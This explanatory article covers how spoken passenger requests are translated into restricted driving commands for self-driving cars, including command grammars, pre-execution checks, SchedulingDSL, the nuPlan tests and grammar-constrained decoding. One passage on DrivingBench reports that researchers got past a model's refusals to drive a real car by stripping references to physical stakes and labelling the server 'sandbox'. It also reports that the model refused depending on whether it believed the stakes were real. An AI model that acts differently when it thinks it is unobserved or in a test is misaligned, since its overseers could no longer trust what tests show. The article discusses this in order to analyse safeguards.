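# Restricting language-model driving commands to a verified grammar of action primitives

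## How does a spoken request reach the controls of a self-driving car?

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the driving. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Since about 2023, engineers have been connecting the two so that passengers can tell the car how to drive in ordinary words instead of picking "sport" or "comfort" from a menu. This is dangerous because language models sometimes get a sentence wrong, and passengers sometimes ask for things that would cause a crash.

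Two defences have emerged. One lets the language model output only commands from a small, formally defined set of maneuvers and settings. The other checks each command against surrounding traffic and written-out traffic rules before the car acts on it. To show where each defence fits, this section next describes how a driving system works without a language model.

### Perception, planning and control

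In *Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction*, Seegert, Moller and Betz (2026) attached a language model to Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system with the usual three parts. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a list of the lanes, traffic lights and nearby road users, with each road user's position and speed. In planning, one program picks the route, another picks the next maneuver, and a third, the motion planner, computes the path and speed for that maneuver. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking many times a second.

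Suppose a passenger on a highway says, "I'm late, get past this truck." The car's perception system has already located the truck, say 30 m ahead, and a car coming up behind in the left lane. The request affects planning, because the ego vehicle (the automated car whose decisions are at issue) needs a new maneuver and perhaps a higher speed. It doesn't change perception or how the control system works the steering. But "I'm late" is not an order, and "get past" leaves open when to move over and how fast to go. A language model is good at filling such gaps as it translates the sentence into a command. In the design by Seegert and colleagues, the model receives the passenger's recorded voice and a few facts about the drive, such as the current speed and the speed limit. A small interface program then passes the resulting command to the planning software, which is otherwise unchanged.

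Speed is one reason to keep the language model from steering the car directly. Translation took 1.7 seconds on average in that system, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 48 m in that time. *From Language to Driving* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the work into two loops. In the slow loop, a small language model specifies the next maneuver and the conditions for it. In the fast loop, conventional planning software recomputes the path at every step and switches to emergency braking if the time to a collision drops below a threshold. When the researchers delayed the model's answers by one, two and three seconds in simulation, the car completed 68, 43 and 37 percent of its instructions, compared with 91 percent in the main experiment, but the share of drives without an at-fault collision stayed at 98 percent.

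### Where a language model can enter

A model can contribute to overtaking the truck in at least four ways, and they differ in how much they leave open.

In the loosest approach, the model writes a free-form script, typically a short one in Python, that directs the planners to, for example, watch the left lane, move over when it clears, speed up, and come back. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier system of their own that works this way, with a very large model writing the script, and it completed 84 percent of instructions in simulation. But a script may contain anything the programming language allows, and no general method can determine in advance what an arbitrary program will do.

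Alternatively, the model picks from a list of action primitives. Each primitive is one maneuver or setting that the car's software can already carry out, such as "change to the left lane". Passing the truck then takes a sequence of three or four primitives, and the motion planner determines how to execute them.

A third route is to set parameters. Some are plain limits, like a maximum speed or a following distance. Others are weights inside the motion planner, which commonly compares candidate paths by adding up penalties, for instance

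cost = a × time lost + b × harsh acceleration + c × closeness to other vehicles,

and takes the path with the lowest total. "I'm late" would raise *a*. This looks gentler than ordering a maneuver, and often it is. Yet if *a* grows large enough beside *c*, the planner will trade distance for time and pass other cars more closely, unless a minimum distance holds as a hard limit outside the sum.

Finally, the model can produce the path itself, or even the steering and pedal commands. Walford (2026), in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude*, describes three researchers who put leading language models in charge of a rented Toyota Corolla on a parking-lot cone course; the car moved "in short, deliberate lurches". The vision-language-action model is a more specialised version, a single network that turns camera images and words into driving. Such a model may produce only a path, with no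 separate command to inspect, which would remove the first of the two defences.

Designs mix these routes. In the system by Seegert and colleagues, for example, a command consists of one action from a finite set and any numbers the action needs, such as "set the maximum speed" with "90 km/h".

### Three sources of an unsafe command

Seegert and colleagues list three things that could compromise a car that carried out a model's output without checking it: false interpretations, hallucinations and malicious commands. The list should also include dangerous requests made without malice. A passenger who is late, drunk or not looking at the road can ask the car to overtake into a gap that isn't there, and the model may translate the request perfectly.

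The second source is a reasonable request that the system misunderstands. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) describes a case from China in early 2026. A driver on a highway at night used a voice command to turn off the reading lights of a Lynk & Co Z20. The car turned off its headlights instead and soon afterwards hit a barrier. According to the Global Times, attempts to switch the headlights back on failed. It is unclear whether a language model interpreted the request, but the system turned a harmless request into a dangerous command.

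Third, a model can output a command that nobody asked for. For example, a passenger might mention to a friend that the truck ahead is slow, and the model outputs a lane change. Or the passenger might ask only for a lane change, and the model also sets a new speed limit.

The obvious remedies address different sources of unsafe commands. Better translation reduces misunderstandings but also conveys reckless requests more accurately. Asking the passenger to confirm, for example with "Shall I change to the left lane?", catches many misunderstandings and stray commands but doesn't stop a passenger who wants to do something dangerous. Both defences examine the command itself, so neither depends on knowing where it came from.

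### Two barriers with different jobs

The first barrier is a command grammar, often called a domain-specific language, which formally defines every command the model may output. If the grammar has no way to express "switch off the brakes", neither a persuasive passenger nor a model error can switch them off through this channel. The grammar is the same on an empty road and in dense fog.

A list of permitted commands restricts the model only if other software enforces it. Autoware's *Driving by Conversation* describes two research systems in which the model's input includes a list of available safe behaviors (slow down, change lanes, stop). Without enforcement, the model can ignore that list. Seegert and colleagues go further by linking each command by hand to a function of the driving software, with bounds on the numbers, so a command without a link has no effect.

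Any useful grammar includes the command "change to the left lane", but carrying it out is dangerous when another car is alongside. A second barrier, the pre-execution check, therefore tests whether the car may carry out a given command at that moment. The check can mistakenly let an unsafe command through (a false acceptance) or refuse a safe one (a false rejection). If no proposed command passes, the car needs a fallback maneuver, usually braking to a stop.

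By definition, the check must be done by software other than the language model that proposed the command, but a design can easily fail to meet this condition. Liu and colleagues describe a safety architecture with two tiers. In the first, the car changes planners only when certain preconditions hold, for example a gap of more than 5 m to the vehicle in front and more than one second left before a collision with the vehicle behind. But the language model writes those preconditions itself, in its script, and a model that misjudges the situation can also choose a poor threshold. The independent protection comes from the second tier, which consists of the motion planners, with their own safety limits, and the emergency braking.

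Two accounts of Lynk & Co's repair after the headlight crash illustrate the two barriers. Ismail reports that after the update only a manual switch can turn the headlights off, which is a change to the grammar because the voice system no longer has the command. The company's statement, as quoted by the Global Times, restricts drivers to the manual switch "while the vehicle is in motion". This is a check, because the command still exists but the state of the car determines whether it goes through. The grammar change is simpler and harder to get wrong, while the check keeps the voice command available in parked cars but relies on one more measurement. Blocking phrases one by one works less well than either. Ismail adds that when owners of other electric cars tried explicit requests to turn off the headlights, these mostly failed, but vague requests about "all" lights still worked on some models.

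### "Always" and "eventually"

Software can check against traffic rules only if the rules are in a form it can evaluate. Such rules are built from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the traffic situation that software can compute, such as "the gap ahead exceeds 20 m". A predicate describes one instant, but traffic rules concern stretches of time. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds during a drive, therefore adds a few operators that extend predicates over time.

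- **Always** *p* is true at a given moment if *p* holds at that moment and at every later one. "The ego vehicle always keeps more than 20 m behind the vehicle ahead."
- **Eventually** *p* is true at a given moment if *p* holds then or at some later one. "The ego vehicle eventually returns to the right lane."

Logicians write "always *p*" as G *p* (for "globally") and "eventually *p*" as F *p* (for "finally"). Each can be written using the other, because "not always *p*" means the same as "eventually not *p*". A rule for the truck might combine both, requiring it to always keep the gap and eventually be back on the right.

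A single moment at 19 m violates the first sentence for good, but no amount of correct driving so far proves that it will hold for the rest of the trip. The second is satisfied as soon as the car is in the right lane, but ten minutes on the left don't violate it, because the car might still return. Engineers therefore add deadlines such as "within 30 seconds", and a check that runs before a maneuver applies "always" only to every moment of the planned stretch. Liu and colleagues also use the related operators "for", which requires a condition to have held for a set duration, and "until", which requires one condition to hold until another becomes true.

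### Spoken maneuvers in research cars and production cars

In a paper at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Liu and colleagues write that mainstream onboard systems "are confined to infotainment and navigation". They cite no survey to support this, but it is mostly right, with one large exception.

Autoware describes Talk2Drive, a system built on GPT-4 that turned remarks as indirect as "I'm in a hurry" into target speeds and control settings for a Lexus on a highway track, an intersection track and a parking lot. The human driver took over 75.9 percent less often than with a baseline that ignored personal preferences. That figure measures how well the driving suited people, and is weak evidence of how the system would handle a dangerous request. Seegert and colleagues carried out basic commands on their research vehicle but tested the full range of request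 types only in simulation, where 29 of 30 runs of a fixed scenario succeeded. Liu and colleagues worked only in simulation.

Tesla's assistant, Grok, can control some cabin functions but not the driving. It launched in 2025 as a chatbot, and in April 2026 Tesla was still telling owners that it "does not issue commands to your vehicle". Electrek reports that the summer 2026 update let it control phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox in addition to navigation. Owners using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, can sometimes get it to take a different way at a junction by setting the indicator early, according to iFeng's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). Asked in July about spoken directions for that software, Tesla's head of AI replied "Working on it", as reported in Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Slips*. The Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without steering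 wheel or pedals, began paid rides in Austin in September 2026. Its riders can talk to Grok about climate and media, but they change the destination through a prompt on their phone. International Business Times' *Tesla Tells Cybercab Riders to Talk to Grok* also quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who said in June that voice commands that control the vehicle were "just a bit too early". BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have assistants that handle general questions and car-related requests, and many Chinese makers' assistants can open a window, according to TechRadar's *Ny Tesla-opdatering gør endelig Grok til den hjælpsomme assistent*.

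The probable exception is Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker. In March 2025 it announced a vision-language-action model that would respond to "Slow down" or "Take the left lane", as Gasgoo reported. Its examples at the i8 launch that July were "drive slower" and "change to the right lane", according to 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches*. Li Auto (2025) then scheduled the model for September 2025 in every car with AD Max, its higher driver-assistance package. The second version began rolling out a year later to nearly one million users, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). This is good evidence that the software reached customers, but the only evidence of how the cars respond to "take the left lane" is the maker's launch claims, with no measured rate of success or refusal. The exception is also narrow, because "take the left lane" is already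 close to an action primitive, whereas Liu and colleagues have in mind open-ended remarks like the one about the truck.

The headlight crash is also evidence against the claim, because headlights are neither entertainment nor navigation. Voice systems in ordinary production cars could control a safety-critical function before most of them could change lanes.

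## What may a permitted command contain?

A command grammar blocks only commands it cannot express, so its vocabulary determines how much protection it gives. Designs range from the strictest, where the model picks a maneuver from a short list, to the loosest, where it writes a program. A looser grammar lets the car follow more passenger requests but relies more on lower-level software for safety.

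### Lists of maneuvers and bounded numbers

The strictest grammar is a fixed list of commands with no numeric parameters. In SanDRA, which a later section covers, the model chooses among twelve pairs of maneuvers. Engineers can test each pair, and no passenger's wording can produce a command outside the list. Such a list is coarse, though, so "a touch slower, please" and "slow down" may have to become the same command.

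The Autoware command format from the previous section solves that by pairing an action with a number inside fixed bounds. The bounds exclude absurd values, but a permitted value can still be wrong for the car's location.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four leading models drive a rented Toyota Corolla on a cone course using bounded commands. Each model had three tools. One returned camera images and the car's current speed and steering, and another braked immediately. The third set the car in motion and required a direction, a steering amount from 0 to 100 percent, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 m/s (roughly 2 to 13 km/h) and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds, after which the car braked. The software rejected any speed above the ceiling, trimmed steering demands to what the car could do, and shut the system off if the measured speed stayed above 6 m/s for half a second.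 It did not check for obstacles, which was left to a person in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake.

The safety driver ended ten of the models' 11 attempts by braking because the car had left the course or was about to hit a curb, traffic island or other obstacle. GPT-6 Astra finished the 127 m course on its second attempt, 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. The car hit nothing and never reached 3 m/s. The limits kept the car slow, which helps a lot in an empty parking lot, but they did little to prevent mistakes, because they permit a hard right turn even when there is an island on the right.

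Limiting the commanded speed also does not guarantee that the car stays within that limit. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol commanded 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s. While the car stood still, its speed controller kept increasing the commanded acceleration, so the car overshot the target speed once it began to roll. A limit on measured speed, such as the 6 m/s cutoff, guards against this kind of error.

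In an earlier version of the interface, the models submitted whole paths, and the software rejected any path the car could not steer. The models then guessed new parameters after each rejection, while the car waited or kept rolling. In one development run, the car moved 2.4 m while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path. Ramabadran and colleagues replaced most rejections with clamping, which changes a value to the nearest permitted one. Clamping works for a steering percentage, but it would not work for a lane change into an occupied gap because that command has no nearest safe version.

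The models' own refusals were a poor substitute for either. During development, GPT-6 Astra often declined to drive a real car, and assurances about the licensed driver and his brake pedal made it decline sooner. It drove on every attempt after the researchers removed most references to physical stakes from the prompt and tool output and put the word "sandbox" in the server's name. A safeguard that depends on such wording should not be relied on heavily. Ramabadran and colleagues also cite a robot-arm test in which the same model refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions.

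### Rules that wait for an event

A passenger may want something that applies later, or only under certain conditions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *μDrive*, designed a language for such preferences and attached it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. A μDrive program is a set of rules, and an active rule changes settings in Apollo's planning software. Their first example concerns a motorway on Madeira where drivers may exceed the normal limit by 10 km/h in good weather. Line by line, it works like this:

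- `rule "Speed management on motorways in Madeira"` gives the rule a name, which has no effect on the driving.
- `trigger entering_motorway` makes the car consider the rule at the moment it joins the motorway.
- `condition !is_raining !is_foggy !is_snowing` requires good weather. The exclamation mark means "not", and all three statements must be true.
- `then increase_max_speed(10)` raises the maximum speed to 10 km/h above its current value.
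- `until exiting_motorway` ends the rule when the car leaves.

This is easy to read, and a passenger could spot a wrong number in it. But the car tests the conditions only when the trigger occurs, so if rain starts ten minutes later, the extra 10 km/h stays in force until the exit. Adding a rule that lowers the maximum speed when rain starts might not help, because μDrive ignores a new rule that conflicts with an active one over the same setting, even when the new rule is more cautious. A command that the passenger gives during the drive takes priority over both rules and deactivates any rule it conflicts with. Wang and colleagues cite a Reddit post as their source for the law, and the rule would still be valid μDrive if the post were wrong.

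The larger problem is the vocabulary. The actions `comply_signs`, `obstacle_dec` and `check_traj` determine whether the car obeys traffic signs, slows down for obstacles and runs safety checks on the planned path. Wang and colleagues concede that exempting the car from some rules may be dangerous in general, but argue that it can help in emergencies when other actions limit speed and stopping distance. Their list of actions also sets no upper limit on the number in `increase_max_speed`. These choices may be defensible for the human users they wrote μDrive for, but a language model confined to the same grammar could produce a valid rule that stops the car from slowing for obstacles.

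The researchers tested μDrive by replaying simulated scenarios in which Apollo had broken Chinese traffic law, crashed or got stuck. In each of ten scenarios, Apollo alone passed between 0 and 40 percent of the runs, and with μDrive rules and commands it passed every run. Most commands took effect in about a tenth of a second, and lane changes in about one second. These are good results for control, but the researchers chose the rules knowing what had gone wrong. The results show that a well-chosen rule can steer the planner, but not that a well-formed rule is safe. One rule also slowed the trip by holding the car to 15 km/h over the last 100 m before an intersection, which takes 24 seconds instead of the 7 it takes at 50 km/h.

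A year later, *FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) added a language model, using GPT-4 to write μDrive rules after an incident. The software finds the violation and the near miss just before it in the driving log, and turns both into images. GPT-4 then proposes a rule, for example to cruise at 30 km/h through a junction when the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 m. The model has to fill in a form defined by a JSON Schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields, so its output is always valid μDrive.

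A repair cost $0.08 and took less than 15 minutes. The time matters more than the money. No passenger is waiting during a repair, so engineers can replay the incident with the new rule and try the rule in ordinary traffic before any car uses it. There is no time for these checks when a passenger makes a spoken request.

### Whole programs

The freest designs let the model write code. In *LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the model writes a program that calls ready-made driving functions. The safety criteria are built into those functions, so they are not part of the text the model writes. *LLM4AD* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a survey by much the same group, explains that code is appealing because it can turn a vague remark such as "hurry" into an exact target speed that fits the situation. Few systems have taken this approach. Of the 31 in the survey's overview, three output code.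 Another 15 output a path, so a command grammar would have nothing to restrict in them.

*Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Python-writing system mentioned in the previous section. The system limits the driving functions to five motion planners: lane keeping, left lane change, right lane change, acceleration and deceleration. It does not restrict the language around them. A model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) writes the whole script in a single call, including the conditions for switching between planners.

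The model identified the passenger's intent in 86 percent of cases and the car completed 84 percent of the instructions, so most of the failures probably came from misunderstanding the passenger rather than from the driving. Five planners were enough for nearly everything in the test. This supports the case for small grammars, because the unrestricted Python around the planners added risk without adding maneuvers. A Python script has to identify which car is "the one behind" and determine how to measure the distance to it, and it can get either wrong.

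### How SchedulingDSL works

For their next system, Liu and colleagues replaced Python with a small language of their own, SchedulingDSL. A script has these ingredients:

- **Measurements.** `gap` and `speed` need no explanation. `thw`, the time headway, is the gap divided by the following car's speed. `ttc`, the time to collision, is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Each applies to a named neighbour, such as `"front"` or `"left_rear"`. Two further functions report whether a lane exists and whether a lane change is complete.
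- **Units.** Numbers carry metres, seconds or metres per second, which makes it harder to confuse a distance with a time.
- **Logic.** Comparisons produce predicates, and "not", "and", "or", "for" and "until" combine them.
- **`then`.** This operator ties a condition to a planner, which takes over once the condition has held.

A predicate *p* is a formula. If ψ is a formula, so are "not ψ" and ψ.for(ℓ), where ℓ is a duration. Any two formulas joined by "and", "or" or "until" also make a formula. ψ.then(*q*) selects planner *q*. The grammar has no loops and no way to define a new function. The action primitives are the planners, and Liu and colleagues give cruising, the two lane changes, acceleration and deceleration as examples.

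Suppose the passenger says that a turn is coming up and the car shouldn't miss it. The model first breaks this into three steps: decelerate, change to the right lane, and accelerate. It then writes a short script for each step, with a stretch of cruising before and after, and reads a new description of the traffic each time. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, which means planning a short way ahead, acting, and planning again.

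The paper's worked example is a left lane change. The system overview shows a shortened script, and an appendix gives the full one, which defines four conditions.

| Name in the script | True when |
|---|---|
| `lane_ok` | There is a lane to the left. |
| `f_r_ok` | In the car's own lane, the vehicle ahead is more than 2 s and more than 5 m away, and a collision with the vehicle behind is more than 1 s away. |
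| `lr_ok` | A collision with the vehicle behind in the left lane is at least 2 s away. |
| `lf_ok` | The vehicle ahead in the left lane meets any one of four tests: it has been doing at least 1.5 m/s for 1 s; it is at least 30 m away; it is at least 1.5 s away; it has been at least as fast as the ego vehicle for 0.5 s. |

Another line joins all four with "and" under the name `llc_ok`. The next line is `llc_ok.then("Left Lane Change")`, and the last two lines return the car to cruising when the lane change is complete. The script takes 143 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in), compared with 622 for roughly the same logic in Python.

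Once the script has selected a planner, the language model has no part in computing the path. Each planner uses model predictive control, which means that at every time step it searches for the sequence of steering and acceleration inputs with the lowest total cost over a short horizon of *N* steps:

minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N)

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), x_k in S_safe, u_k in A.

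Here x is the state of the car, u is the control input, and f is a model of how the car responds. The costs ℓ and V differ between planners, so one planner changes lanes and another slows down. A is the set of inputs the car can accept, and S_safe is the set of states that count as safe. The condition on S_safe is a hard limit rather than a penalty in the sum. The car carries out only the first input of the sequence, then solves the problem again.

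The emergency brake sits outside all this and overrides whichever planner the script has selected.

### The nuPlan test

Liu and colleagues tested the system in nuPlan, a simulator that reconstructs city traffic from about 1,300 hours of real driving. They used 1,050 pairs, each matching an instruction with a 15-second traffic scenario. Lane changes make up 41 percent of the instructions, and the rest include overtaking, pulling over and changing speed. The phrasing is deliberately indirect; for example, one request to speed up is worded "Bro, we just got smoked by bicycles."

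A model with half a billion parameters completed 91 percent of instructions using SchedulingDSL, while a 671-billion-parameter model writing Python completed 84 percent. Both systems finished 99 percent of the scenarios without a collision.

The new language doesn't deserve all the credit, because the small model had also been through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could revise its plan at each step. An ablation, which removes components to see what each one contributes, separates some of this:

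| Trained by reinforcement learning | Writes SchedulingDSL | Replans at each step | Instructions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no (Python) | no | 0.00 |
| yes | no (Python) | no | 0.00 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.77 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.91 |

The small model could not write a working plan in Python, with or without training. With SchedulingDSL it became usable, and with replanning it outperformed the large model. There is no run of the large model writing SchedulingDSL, so we can't tell how much a restricted language helps a model that is already good at code. It might help quite a bit, since Liu and colleagues report that the large model often broke the required answer format, so the downstream software couldn't read its output.

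The small model kept to the language partly because training rewarded valid scripts, whereas the form in FixDrive forces GPT-4 to do so. A valid script earned half the reward, and one that also completed the task without a safety violation earned all of it. With too much training, the model settled on almost the same plan for every scene, and its test score fell sharply while its training reward kept rising.

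In the delay test from the previous section, the system completed many fewer instructions when answers were slower, but it was hardly less safe. Most of the instructions need a lane change, and the gap in traffic has often closed by the time the answer arrives. The delay also adds up because the model has to answer several times per instruction.

None of this measures how the system handles a dangerous request, because the benchmark has no score for refusing an instruction. About 70 percent of the instructions involve risky maneuvers, but they are all ordinary passenger requests. Liu and colleagues list adversarial instructions among the hazards and write that any real deployment would require independent safety constraints.

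### Who sets the safety thresholds?

In SchedulingDSL, the language model chooses the safety conditions. Its prompt contains example scripts, with instructions to adapt them to the scene, identify which safety checks would allow swift execution, and keep the conditions minimal. The grammar restricts which quantities a condition may mention but sets no minimum for any of them. For example, `ttc("left_rear")>=2*s` would still be valid with 0 in place of 2, and the model can also omit the condition entirely.

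Training discourages this, because a script that causes a collision loses half the reward. But the penalty applies only to situations that came up in training, so it is least effective for a strange request in unusual traffic.

Even the published example has conditions that are too weak. `lf_ok`, the condition on the vehicle ahead in the left lane, is true if any one of four tests passes, and the easiest requires only that the vehicle be moving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. If the ego vehicle is doing 50 km/h and a car 10 m ahead in the left lane is doing 10 km/h, the condition is true, although the two would collide within a second of being in the same lane. `lr_ok` uses time to collision, which engineers usually compute as infinite for two cars at equal speed because they are not closing on each other. A car in the left lane 2 m behind the ego vehicle's bumper therefore passes if it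 is travelling at the same speed.

In both cases the script would call for a lane change that no careful driver would make, and only the planner's constraints and the emergency brake could prevent it. These may well be enough. If so, the conditions in the script mostly serve to pick a good moment for the maneuver, and Liu and colleagues overstate their role by counting them as the first of two tiers of safety.

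The grammar could provide a simple, partial remedy by setting a minimum for each threshold, so that a headway below, say, 1.5 seconds is a syntax error. The software could also give each planner a fixed set of conditions, which the model may add to but not remove. LaMPilot came closer to this in 2024 by putting its safety criteria inside the driving functions.

| System | Who sets the safety limits | What protects the car if a permitted command is bad |
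|---|---|---|
| Ramabadran and colleagues (DrivingBench) | The researchers | Low speed and a person at the brake |
| Wang and colleagues (μDrive) | Apollo's developers, though a rule can change them | Apollo's planner, except for checks that a rule has switched off |
| Ma and colleagues (LaMPilot) | Whoever writes the driving functions | Criteria inside those functions |
| Liu and colleagues (SchedulingDSL) | The language model in the script, the engineers in the planners | Constrained planners and an emergency brake |

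### What "verified" means for a primitive

Papers in this field like to call their primitives verified or safe, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Sometimes "verified" means little more than that engineers put the maneuver on a list. Liu and colleagues suggest extending their Python system with further "verified planners", but describe no procedure for verifying one. Such a list is still useful because it excludes everything else, but it provides no evidence about the maneuvers it includes.

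Elsewhere, "verified" means that the primitive did well in simulation. The nuPlan test is serious by the field's standards, but its 1,050 scenarios of 15 seconds add up to less than four and a half hours of driving. A collision-free score of 0.99 means that roughly ten scenarios had a collision, or about one for every 25 minutes of driving. The scenarios are harder than average driving, so the rate on an ordinary trip should be lower, but the test is too small to show that a primitive is safe enough for public roads.

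The most demanding sense is that the planner computes every path under constraints it may not break, as the SchedulingDSL planners do. This is much stronger than being on a list of permitted commands, but it protects only as well as the constraints describe the danger. Liu and colleagues don't specify what S_safe contains or how the planner predicts the movements of other cars. Their formal problem statement requires the car to stay safe with at least a chosen probability, but they write that the system does not explicitly enforce this.

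Verifying the primitives one at a time is not enough, because much of the safety of "accelerate" depends on when the car does it. In an experiment with the earlier Python system, Liu and colleagues ran each of the five planners on its own through the benchmark, with no script to switch between them. Deceleration alone finished 99 percent of the scenarios without a collision, the left lane change 95 percent, and acceleration only 57 percent. They do not report whether the emergency brake was active in those runs, and the simulator is strict, since even replayed recordings of human drivers scored only 86 percent. Still, they describe all five planners as safety-constrained, and the same planners reached 99 percent when a script chose when to use each one.

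## How is a free-form request turned into a permitted command, and how often is it the wrong one?

Translating a passenger's request into a command can fail in two ways. The output may not be a command at all, or it may be a valid command for the wrong maneuver. In the second case, the planner can correctly execute a lane change when the passenger asked to stop. Engineers have largely solved the first problem, but one of their solutions can turn harmless invalid outputs into valid commands for the wrong maneuver.

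### What the model has to write

In their study of Autoware at the Technical University of Munich, Seegert and colleagues sorted passenger requests into five categories and based their command format on those categories.

| Category | What the passenger wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | To know something about the car or the trip | "When do we arrive?" |
| Mission control | To set a destination, or start or stop the automated drive | "Start driving." |
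| Configuration | To change how the car drives from now on | "Brake more gently." |
| Cooperation | A maneuver in the current traffic | "Overtake that car." |
| Intervention | To correct something the car has misjudged | "The light is green." |

Each command names its category as well as the action and its values. A request to drive no faster than 90 km/h becomes:

```
command_type: CONFIG
action: SET_PARAM
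parameters:
  - name: max_vel
    value: 90.0
```

The interface program then looks up the action in the mapping the engineers wrote by hand. Each entry leads to one message, service call or setting in Autoware. The categories follow what passengers ask for rather than how Autoware divides its software, so another driving system could use the same commands with a new mapping. Writing the mapping by hand is slow, but it means the car gains an ability only when an engineer adds it.

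### Three ways to get a valid command

The simplest method is to ask the model for a permitted command. The Munich prompt describes the task and the format, gives the car's current status, and shows a few sample requests with the correct commands. A good model then follows the pattern nearly every time, but nothing forces it to. Some systems handle deviations by searching the model's text for known phrases. *ReAL-AD* (2025) does this with four sets of text patterns, for direction, lane, speed and emergencies. Searching can find a command surrounded by extra text, but a poorly written pattern can also match "left" in a sentence about why the car should not go left.

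A stricter method is to reject and retry. A parser, a program that tests whether a text follows a grammar, reads the output. If it finds an error, the system asks the model again, often with the error message attached. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation and doesn't guarantee a valid output, because every allowed attempt can fail. At the Munich system's 1.7 seconds per translation, a car at 100 km/h travels about 95 m during two failed attempts. Repeated failure probably means that the request doesn't fit the grammar, and the car can tell the passenger so.

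Grammar-constrained decoding prevents the error instead. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the version that *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, a parser runs alongside the model and intervenes before each choice:

1. The model computes its probabilities for the next token.
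2. The parser takes the text so far and lists every token after which a valid command is still possible.
3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The software chooses a token from those that remain and appends it to the text.
5. The steps repeat until the software chooses the marker that ends the output, which the parser allows only after a complete command.

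If *p* is the model's probability for a token, the masked probability is

q(token) = p(token) / Z if the parser allows the token, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the sum of *p* over all allowed tokens.

Take a grammar with four commands:

command → `turn` side, or `slow_down`, or `stop`

side → `left`, or `right`

The passenger says, "Left here, please." With invented but plausible probabilities, decoding goes like this:

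| Text so far | The model's probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "Sure" 0.60, `turn` 0.30, `left` 0.05, `slow_down` 0.02, `stop` 0.01, others 0.02 | `turn` 0.91, `slow_down` 0.06, `stop` 0.03 |
| `turn` | `left` 0.90, `right` 0.01, others 0.09 | `left` 0.99, `right` 0.01 |
| `turn left` | end of output 0.80, others 0.20 | end of output 1.00 |

The model's most likely first word was "Sure", which the parser blocks. It also blocks `left`, because no command in this grammar starts with that word. With the mask, the model produces exactly `turn left` with a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.22 without it.

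The masking has to happen inside the program that runs the model, so a carmaker must run the model itself or find a provider that offers masking. Masking is usually fast, but a small detail of the grammar can slow it down. In *From Cloud to Edge*, Aburaddaha and Rawashdeh (2026) used masking in a system that writes pothole warnings for drivers. A warning took about 30 seconds when their grammar limited the length of the text fields, and 0.71 seconds without those limits.

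### Valid commands for the wrong maneuver

Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees that every finished output is in the grammar, but not that it matches the request. For example, the grammar would still allow `turn right` as the output for "Left here, please."

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how often valid output is wrong. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the prompt merely asked for the right format or the decoder enforced it, but 91.5 percent were correct with the prompt alone and only 48.0 percent with enforcement. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations, such as an otherwise correct entry of 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Retrying doesn't help, because such an entry parses without error. The equivalent for a car would be a command that changes the right setting but gives the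 wrong speed.

The mask itself probably didn't cause this drop. *CRANE* (2025) notes that if a model always picks its most likely token, a sound masking method doesn't change an output that was already in the grammar. All the free outputs in Ray's test were valid, so something else probably differed between the two conditions. It may have been the prompt, or the order and spacing of the fields, which a parser often ignores but a mask may enforce.

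Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reached a similar conclusion about earlier reports of damage. They tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and word puzzles. With the same prompt and required format, masked output was at least as accurate as free output. They also proved that masking can't lower the probability of the right answer. A valid answer's masked probability is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values at each step, none of which exceeds 1. In the example above, the masked probability is 0.216 / (0.33 × 0.91 × 0.80), or 0.90.

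The proof is sound, but it doesn't address how the mask affects the probability of wrong commands, which matters most in a car. Suppose a passenger says, "Turn it down a bit," meaning the speed. The model gives `turn` a probability of 70 percent and `slow_down` 20 percent. After `turn`, it would nearly always continue with "down", leaving `left` and `right` with 1 percent each. Without a mask, the most likely output is "turn down", which the parser rejects, and the car does nothing. The mask allows `turn` because two valid commands begin with it, but then allows only `left` or `right` to follow. Masking raises the probability of `slow_down` from 20 to 22 percent, as the proof requires, but it also raises the probability that the car receives a command to turn from 1.4 to 78 percent.

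An unreadable driving command is much safer than a wrong one, whereas unreadable and wrong answers on a mathematics test both score zero.

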